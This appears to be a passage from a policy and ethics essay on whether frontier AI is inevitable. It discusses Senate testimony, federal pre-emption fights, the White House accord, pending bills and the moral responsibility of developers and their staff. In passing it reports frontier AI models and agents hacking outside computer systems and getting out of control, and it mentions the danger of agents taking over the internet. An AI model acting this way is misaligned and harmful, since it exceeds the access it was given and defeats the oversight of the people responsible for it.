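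Senator Cory Booker used the same image, saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents this as a senator invoking the industry's metaphor, but by her own record Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or it may just be a common thing to say about new technology.

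Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed a pause at the second hearing by predicting that it wouldn't occur. He mentioned the experts who wanted one and said, "I don't think it's going to happen", comparing AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months.

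Leach takes the remark as a sign that belief in inevitability had led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. That is a fair reading, though Blumenthal said only that a pause would not happen, not that it was impossible. It is an odd prediction for a senator to make, since his own vote would help decide whether a pause happens. And if the problem with a gold rush is that nobody is enforcing any rules, the obvious remedy is for lawmakers to write them.

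Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley later introduced a bill that would require the most powerful AI developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but he still wanted a government check on release. His doubt may have narrowed what he was willing to ask for, because a test before release doesn't limit training.

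Leach also noticed that senators tended to drop witnesses' hedges when repeating their claims. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added that current systems couldn't do these things. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach coded the testimony alone, so her judgements can't be compared with a second reader's. She chose quotations to illustrate her themes but didn't count how often each theme came up or how often anyone contradicted it. Some of her examples also need a good deal of interpretation. For instance, she grants that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable, but finds the assumption implicit in his testimony.

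Leach's figures are also inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified but also that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, and she lists more than sixteen witnesses. Industry's share was therefore either 48% or 63%, and neither quite supports her statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it. The share also depends on how she classifies participants, since she counts Bengio, who wanted a pause, as partly from the technology industry.

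The study's bigger limitation is that it can't show cause. Senators may have believed AI was unstoppable before any witness testified, as Booker's remark suggests. To find out whether the framing changes minds, researchers would have to run an experiment. They could give people the same facts about AI and its dangers, tell a randomly chosen half that nobody can stop it, and compare the two groups' support for a legal limit. Both groups would need the same information about the dangers because a message that AI is coming soon can frighten people as well as discourage them, and the two effects might change support in opposite directions. Leach's study is good evidence that senators heard the claim and repeated it, but it doesn't show whether they would have legislated differently without it.

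### Whether AI can be both unstoppable and fragile

Leach ends with an apparent contradiction. Industry witnesses described AI as inevitable, yet treated it as so fragile that anything beyond very light regulation might stall it.

Global progress in AI could be unstoppable even if U.S. leadership is fragile. Dally urged the senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Someone could consistently believe that the world will get advanced AI whatever Congress does, and that a badly written American law would mean the world gets it from China. Leach doesn't consider this possibility.

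But once this defence shifts the worry to who leads, the argument no longer depends on AI being inevitable. The speaker is left with the race rationale and has to argue it separately for each rule.

The defence also doesn't cover everything that industry witnesses told the senators. Altman said that a new law must not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers, and Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" that would reduce risks "without hindering innovation". Neither was talking about China in those remarks. If a law can hinder innovation, lawmakers have some control over its speed. A witness can reasonably argue that the harm from slowing AI through regulation would outweigh the benefits. But a witness who also tells a senator that slowing AI is impossible must explain why American law would slow everyone in America without changing when anyone gets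 the technology.

### Critics and safety advocates who also sound certain

People outside technology companies also talk this way. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos whose writers agree on very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" celebrates markets and unlimited growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) works on the harm that existing systems do to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked, among other things, whether each manifesto left room for people to change AI's course.

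Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI treats human extinction as virtually certain unless governments build a global "off switch". Andreessen thinks free markets and technology are the only route to prosperity, so he sees any other kind of governance as an obstacle. DAIR rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, but on their reading it still expects the technology to deepen existing injustice unless communities organise against it. They argue that all three present the future as fixed except for the one intervention each favours.

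That "except" matters more than Oldenburg and Papyshev allow. If MIRI says that disaster will follow unless governments act together, it is treating the outcome as dependent on what governments decide, which is the opposite of what Dally's claim that the genie is out of the bottle implies. MIRI's warning is no more determinist than a warning that a bridge will collapse without repairs. The paper also makes a more useful criticism, that certainty of this sort leaves out the alternatives. A legislator who hears that the choice is between an off switch and extinction may never ask about safety standards or liability. Dally's claim could likewise keep a legislator from asking about an off switch.

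The comparison rests on a single text for each group, and any group is likely to sound most certain in a manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinist assumptions in the policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States, China and others, but they say it's unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that official strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments had therefore been making the claim themselves before the Senate held its hearings, which makes it harder to treat the claim as something the industry planted.

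### The fight over state laws

The race rationale has been the most important form of the inevitability claim in American lawmaking since 2025. It has featured in a long dispute over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration turned from managing AI's risks to winning the race with China, which meant removing regulation it considered burdensome. The administration set out this policy in an action plan in July 2025, an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, but states kept passing AI laws.

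Supporters of pre-emption argue that America has to stay ahead, that complying with fifty different sets of rules would slow its companies down, and that Congress should therefore set a single national standard. The worry about compliance is reasonable for a small company that sells software in every state, but less persuasive for frontier developers, which are few and rich.

In June, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and issue a report with each new frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with existing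 state laws and found that its requirements for these plans closely tracked those in the state laws.

If the federal duties were much the same as the state ones, the state duties can't have seriously threatened America's lead, or the draft would have threatened it too. The draft would mainly have stopped states from adding anything stronger until 2029. Amodei had written in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. On that timetable, the three years would have covered the period in which stronger rules might have made a difference. Powerful AI would have arrived before the states regained their authority, and anyone who had called it inevitable would have seemed right.

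A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office includes both familiar arguments, that "America must lead the world in artificial intelligence" and that uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork".

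After a summer in which AI agents broke into computer systems, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding safety standards set by the government and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The privacy group EPIC holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

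By December, opponents of pre-emption had made a lot of progress. Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The change may have reduced Obernolte's support, since he is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

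The race with China was still on, and the president was still talking about winning it, but by then lawmakers had seen frontier models get out of control. This suggests that the argument about the race had been persuasive partly because the danger from AI itself still seemed hypothetical.

### The White House accord

President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. On September 29, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document with one page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

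Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

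The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws might eventually make sense. The signatories read the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

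Every layer of the accord is about how companies manage the systems they build, not how fast they build them, even though Amodei had called 17 days earlier for the whole industry to slow down and most of the other signatories' companies had responded warmly. The government kept the measures that help people live with more powerful AI and left out the ones that would delay it, as the second step of the critics' argument would predict. This doesn't prove the argument, because Trump had other reasons to avoid limits, including a general dislike of regulation.

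There is also reason to doubt that the four layers would hold under pressure. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The fourth layer depends on a board that can overrule its chief executive. O'Sullivan recounts that when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board members resigned instead.

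Outside auditors may turn out to be the most useful part. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire auditors. That deadline is firmer than anything in the accord's original terms, and it came from a government whose stated policy is that companies should police themselves.

The administration had already done more than its rhetoric suggested. In the summer, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no law required it to, and offered the model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Altman calling this "bad news" and notes that officials approved the wider launch in July. The delay was short and affected only access to a model that already existed. Still, officials who can delay a release by asking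 cannot credibly say that the government has no influence over when people get a new model.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Legislators from both parties have been proposing stronger powers since at least July, when Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The three bills now getting the most attention go well beyond emergencies. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they would control, as a comparison by Hashim and colleagues shows.

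| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before release | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
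| Control over pace | The regulator can require limits | Not directly | Not directly |

The last row matters most for the inevitability claim. In 2023, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee dismissed a pause in a single sentence, but three years later members of both parties have drafted a bill that would create a legal power to slow AI down. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight of their research. In effect, the centre could forbid companies to hand AI development over to AI.

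In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and says that no industry gets to police itself. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work. Don Beyer attributes the urgency to recent AI incidents and experts' warnings. None of the three presents the bill as a way to slow AI or rebuts the idea that AI is unstoppable.

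Developers have been less bold than these legislators, including Anthropic, which told the public in September that the industry had to slow down. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the then-current version of the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic may have been aiming for something that a Republican Congress would pass. But if Hashim is right, the draft would have given lawmakers less power to impose the slowdown that Anthropic had called for a month earlier.

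The claim that AI is inevitable hasn't closed the debate, but it is harder to say whether it has delayed legislation. More than three years after the first of the hearings that Leach studied, Congress has yet to pass a law on the safety of frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. O'Sullivan would expect this inaction. But as Schiff points out, Congress has also failed to regulate social media, and no one needed to persuade it that social media was a force of nature. A legislature that seldom passes technology laws would have much the same record whether or not its members believed AI was inevitable.

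Time is the bills' main weakness. The current Congress ends on January 3, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures, including the limits on pace, would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in the first week of January, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028. In September, Amodei described the danger of AI agents taking over the internet as 6 to 12 months away.

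## Judging a developer's responsibility when others would build it anyway

Until some legislature passes binding limits, the people who decide how fast frontier AI advances are mostly executives and the researchers who work for them. Critics say that describing AI as a wave, a genie or a force of nature hides these people. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that company leaders acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and then excuse themselves by saying that they "can't stop the train" but can race more safely than the competition. (So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

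The charge is right, since somebody approves each training run and could refuse. But identifying the people who decide doesn't tell us how much to blame them. If another company would have built the same system a few months later, an executive can admit making the decision and still deny that it did much harm. This is the replaceability argument, which philosophers were discussing long before anyone applied it to AI.

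### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is in poor health and can't find work. His wife's job supports them and their small children, but it strains the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory won't close if George refuses. The post will go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and would pursue the research faster.

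If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, beyond our responsibility for what we fail to stop others from doing. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. In Williams's view, it attacks George's integrity to require him to give that up whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best consequences. Williams doesn't claim that the refusal would mean fewer weapons.

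Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He saw that if "someone else will do it" excuses a weapons scientist, it also seems to excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs. But he thought the argument was very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their results.

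People who use this excuse may mean that their act makes only a tiny difference, or that it makes no difference at all. Glover answers the first claim with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits want to do it again, but some of them have moral qualms. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

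Glover concludes that we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction, not as zero. If a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He applies this "principle of divisibility" to harms that build up gradually, but not to all-or-nothing outcomes such as election results, where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

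The speed of AI development is mostly a matter of degree, while whether anyone ever builds an uncontrollable system is closer to all or nothing. A company whose research and products bring a dangerous system forward by a week can't dismiss that week as negligible, because fifty such contributions add up to about a year.

The bean example doesn't settle George's case, though, because if he refuses, the other chemist will cause all the harm he would have caused. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone acted like George, because a full description of what George does includes that an equally qualified replacement is waiting. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be no worse.

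Glover finds arguments about side effects more promising. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which rival applicants may not care about. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a lie for years, and may become less honest outside work too. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". One of his examples is a run on a currency, in which falling confidence leads people to stop buying it, which lowers confidence further.

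Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse the job. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking it. Glover also criticizes people who would refuse whatever the consequences. He cites Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me, and objects that following it can mean keeping one's own hands clean in a way that harms other people.

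### When no other outcome was possible

In a 1969 paper, "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility", Harry Frankfurt challenged a different part of the excuse, the common assumption that we are responsible for what we did only if we could have done otherwise. In his main example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will make him do it if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

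Frankfurt proposed a narrower excuse, under which people are not responsible for something they did *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Jones can't use this excuse, since Black played no part in his reasons.

Philosophers still argue about such cases. One objection concerns how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then Frankfurt has assumed that a person can be responsible for a decision that earlier events made certain, which his opponents deny. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. A 1978 argument by Peter van Inwagen bears more directly on AI. He argued that nobody is responsible for a state of affairs that they could not have prevented. On his view, a company that couldn't have prevented superintelligence would not be responsible for the fact that the world contains such a system, though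 it could still be responsible for training one.

### What carries over to companies

Unlike Jones, OpenAI has nobody waiting to force it to act, so we don't need Frankfurt to show that it is responsible for starting a training run. His "only because" test is more useful. If a company would build superintelligence for money or glory even without rivals, its rivals don't explain its conduct and can't excuse it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. A company worth that much has reasons to keep building that have nothing to do with China. Those reasons may not be decisive, but outsiders can't simply take an executive's word that they aren't.

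As in George's case, the replacement might be worse, and a developer who thinks so has a serious point. But George is applying for a single post, so if he takes it, the other chemist can't. A new AI company doesn't displace existing ones in this way. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI carried on, so there were two companies instead of one.

Suppose three companies each build a system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful fourth company adds a system with a 1% chance. The average risk per system falls from 2% to 1.75%. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 5.9% to 6.8%. The fourth company makes the world safer only if it changes what the other three do.

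George also needs the wage and has no power over the laboratory, but executives at frontier companies raise the money, lobby legislators and affect how hard their rivals push. So8res isn't sure whether being able to build such a dangerous technology more safely than others makes it moral to build it, but thinks that anyone who does so has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances. That seems right, and it means that being replaceable could reduce a developer's blame for building while adding to its other duties.

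The companies also can't all be right that their replacements would be less careful. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. If four companies each claim to be the most careful, at least three are wrong. Those three can't justify building by saying that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead.

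The replaceability argument could also excuse everyone at once. If two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. He defines the people who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. For frontier AI, that group might be the few leading American developers, or it might have to include their Chinese rivals. A developer in the group can't excuse itself by pointing to the others, since they could all do the same. It may have a good reason not to stop alone, but that doesn't justify refusing to stop if the others would stop too.

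### The careful company's reply

The developers' best reply is that a careful company can influence how AI is built even if it can't stop AI from being built. Amodei argued in November that when a sizable number of companies and states can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top".

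The strategy is meant to work by influencing other companies. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that they can adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its practices attract good researchers, so competitors who want to hire them have to match those practices. Amodei sometimes sees similar pressure from customers and the media, in addition to the messages from new recruits. He insists that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

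If this works, it answers the complaint that Anthropic merely added another system to the world, because the other systems get safer too. Embedded evaluators are a fair example, since Altman promised similar oversight soon after Anthropic did. But most of the evidence is Amodei's own account. The mechanism should also work best for practices that recruits notice and competitors can copy cheaply. A slower pace is expensive to copy, and delaying a model will attract few customers.

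Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for leading, because Anthropic could have some of the influence from second or third place. Only the extra influence gained by being first can justify leading, and it has to outweigh the extra speed. Amodei doesn't estimate either in the essay's account of the strategy.

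Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left partly out of doubt that the company's existence had made the world any better. In an open letter published on December 1, Zarkesh argued that Anthropic's belief that it alone will take the right precautions has sped up the race and made cooperation between companies harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). Amodei applied the same standard when he wrote that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist.

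An invented example shows what they disagree about. If a careful company stays out of the race, its rivals will build superintelligence in 2036, with a 20% chance of disaster. If it joins, it has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of disaster if it does. The average risk is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. But the added competition brings the date forward to 2034, so safety researchers lose two years. Suppose each lost year adds a fixed number of percentage points to the risk, whoever builds it first.

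| The careful company | Date | Risk if a lost year adds 2 points | Risk if a lost year adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 2036 | 20% | 20% |
| Joins, and rivals don't change | 2034 | 18% | 22% |
| Joins, and rivals copy it enough to cut their own risk from 20% to 15% | 2034 | 16% | 20% |

If a lost year adds 4 percentage points to the risk of disaster and rivals don't change, the company has made the world more dangerous, even though its executives could truthfully say that its system is safer than anyone else's, with an 18% chance of disaster against 28% for a rival's. With a race to the top, a lost year can add up to 4 points, instead of 3, before the company increases the overall risk.

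So a lot depends on how much a year of safety research is worth. In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which suggests that losing a year greatly increases it. He could reply that Anthropic has brought the date forward by weeks, not years, or that the lost years were early ones, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. The second reply becomes less convincing as models improve. The table also leaves out the benefits of having AI two years sooner, such as new treatments for people who are ill now.

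### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees are in the position most like George's. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8 he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone and that their safety work, though he didn't call it fake, was inadequate under such competitive pressure. He also thought researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Bengio's letter quotes him telling *Time* about an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people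 accept the race and just try to do their own work as safely as possible. This could become one of Glover's spirals, since each person who stays for that reason makes it look more certain that someone else would do the work.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. The two men seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what an individual worried about it should do.

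In October Bengio asked employees of the frontier companies who truly prioritise safety to leave. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that for years he played down the risks of his own research because he loved it. Employees with interesting, well-paid jobs should probably consider whether a similar bias affects their reasons for staying.

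Bengio also wants people to join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders to satisfy, and it gives employees what George lacked, a useful job somewhere else. But it still builds AI, and if its methods made AI more reliable, companies might deploy AI faster, so Bengio's project has to pass the test in the table too.

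The case for staying is strongest for people whose judgement affects how safe a system is. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had written reports on catastrophic risk from AI, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Someone indifferent to safety could do real damage in that job. If everyone who worries about extinction resigned, the people who don't worry about it would make all the decisions.

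The case is weaker for someone in Coxon's job. A pretraining researcher makes models more capable, so if an equally good replacement is available, staying does nothing for safety unless the researcher also gets the company to be more careful. Without one, leaving slows the company a little.

How much a resignation achieves depends on who notices. Coxon's attracted enormous attention, but the tenth one like it probably won't. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that Anthropic had made a similar call in June. So Anthropic's support for a slowdown didn't originate with the resignation, though the resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke.

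It did prompt at least one other person to speak. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and had planned to explain why later. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) appeared three days after Coxon's posts and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton was about to join the evaluator METR. That move avoids much of George's dilemma, because Benton can keep using what he knows without helping to build the next model, but it works only while the companies let evaluators in.

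People who stay because of their influence should be able to give examples of it. They can check whether their objections have ever changed a decision, and write down in advance what would make them leave. Someone who can't think of anything that would make them leave is probably staying for another reason.

### Signs that a claim of "no choice" is sincere

Whether executives sincerely believe they are trapped in a race matters to anyone who has to deal with them, even though sincerity doesn't make the claim true. Executives who believe it should welcome help in getting out, while those who merely find the race convenient will resist. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* complained that companies admit catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race". Altman told the same council that "We have a choice in front of us". Bengio answered in his letter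 that the chief executives' conduct was "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". Outsiders can look for evidence of what these executives believe in what their companies promise, pay for and support.

A developer that races only because others do should be willing to promise to stop if the others verifiably stop. The promise wouldn't require it to do anything if they never did, so refusing would suggest that it has other reasons to race. Hassabis came close to making this promise in Davos, when he said he would favour a pause if all the other big companies agreed. Amodei's promise is different: Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Under that condition, a company with no plan for aligning superintelligence could continue as long as it believed it would find one, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows.

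The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. The old pledge was easier to test, because outsiders are more likely to see that a company has lost control of a model than to know what its executives believe. A promise to stop is most useful if it specifies in advance what would trigger it and lets someone outside the company judge whether that has happened.

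A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of its responsibility than its promises. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it has taken bold stands and sometimes made substantial sacrifices to do admirable things. But if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, responsible practices also attract recruits and customers, which partly offsets the sacrifice. The most convincing sacrifices are those that earn a company no credit, such as delaying a model for reasons it can't make public.

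Support for binding rules is harder to fake, as long as the rules would bind the company supporting them. In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself, and it would control the pace of frontier development. These last two elements would restrict Anthropic's main business. But Mowshowitz thought the company's draft bill, which leaked in October, was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei may have gone further since then. Legislators can find out by asking Anthropic to endorse specific wording for all five elements, including the penalties.

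Finally, a developer that says competition has trapped it shouldn't lobby against attempts to coordinate. Amodei does fairly well here, since he signed the employees' petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. But playing down the danger can also undermine coordination, because voters won't accept expensive limits on something that sounds fairly safe. So8res criticises Amodei for a television interview in September, where Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. On So8res's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he called the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Amodei's company, had just put the risk above 10%. Amodei may honestly think it is lower, but a legislator who heard only the interview would not have known that his colleague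 was so much more worried.

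## Deciding how much public deliberation is owed

A developer can be responsible for a decision without owing anyone a discussion of it. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes but isn't expected to consult the public about brake pads. Anyone who thinks developers owe public deliberation about frontier AI has to explain why their decisions are different, and show whether that explanation still holds if advanced AI is inevitable. Political philosophy offers four grounds: the decisions affect other people, they expose people to risk without consent, they are hard to reverse, and the decision-makers are accountable to nobody.

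### People whom the decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Medieval lawyers took a version of it from Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970). The principle seems to clearly apply to frontier AI, since developers themselves expect it to change nearly everyone's work, health and safety.

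The principle has serious critics. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer may affect them more than any election, but they don't get a vote on it. Robert Goodin, who is friendlier to the principle, raised another difficulty in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). We can't know whom a decision will affect until it is made, so to be safe we must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. On most questions that would be almost the whole world. Some philosophers would therefore give a say only to people bound by a law. On their view, the public has no claim to a say in a developer's training run, because the run doesn't bind anyone, though citizens still have a claim to a say in the laws on training.

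Being affected by a decision isn't enough to give someone a say in it. A person's claim to a say is stronger when they have a lot at stake, and stronger still when they have a right to what is at stake, such as the right not to be killed. Nozick's suitors lack this stronger claim because they have no right to marry the woman they propose to.

Inevitability removes only part of this claim. If nobody can prevent superintelligence, nobody can take part in deciding whether it will exist. But somebody will still decide when it arrives, what safeguards it has and who can use it, and those decisions affect the same people.

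### Risk without consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an essay for Truthdig, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company. Torres thinks AI executives have said worse about their own products and kept developing them, and calls it tyranny to build such a technology "without the permission or consent of the people".

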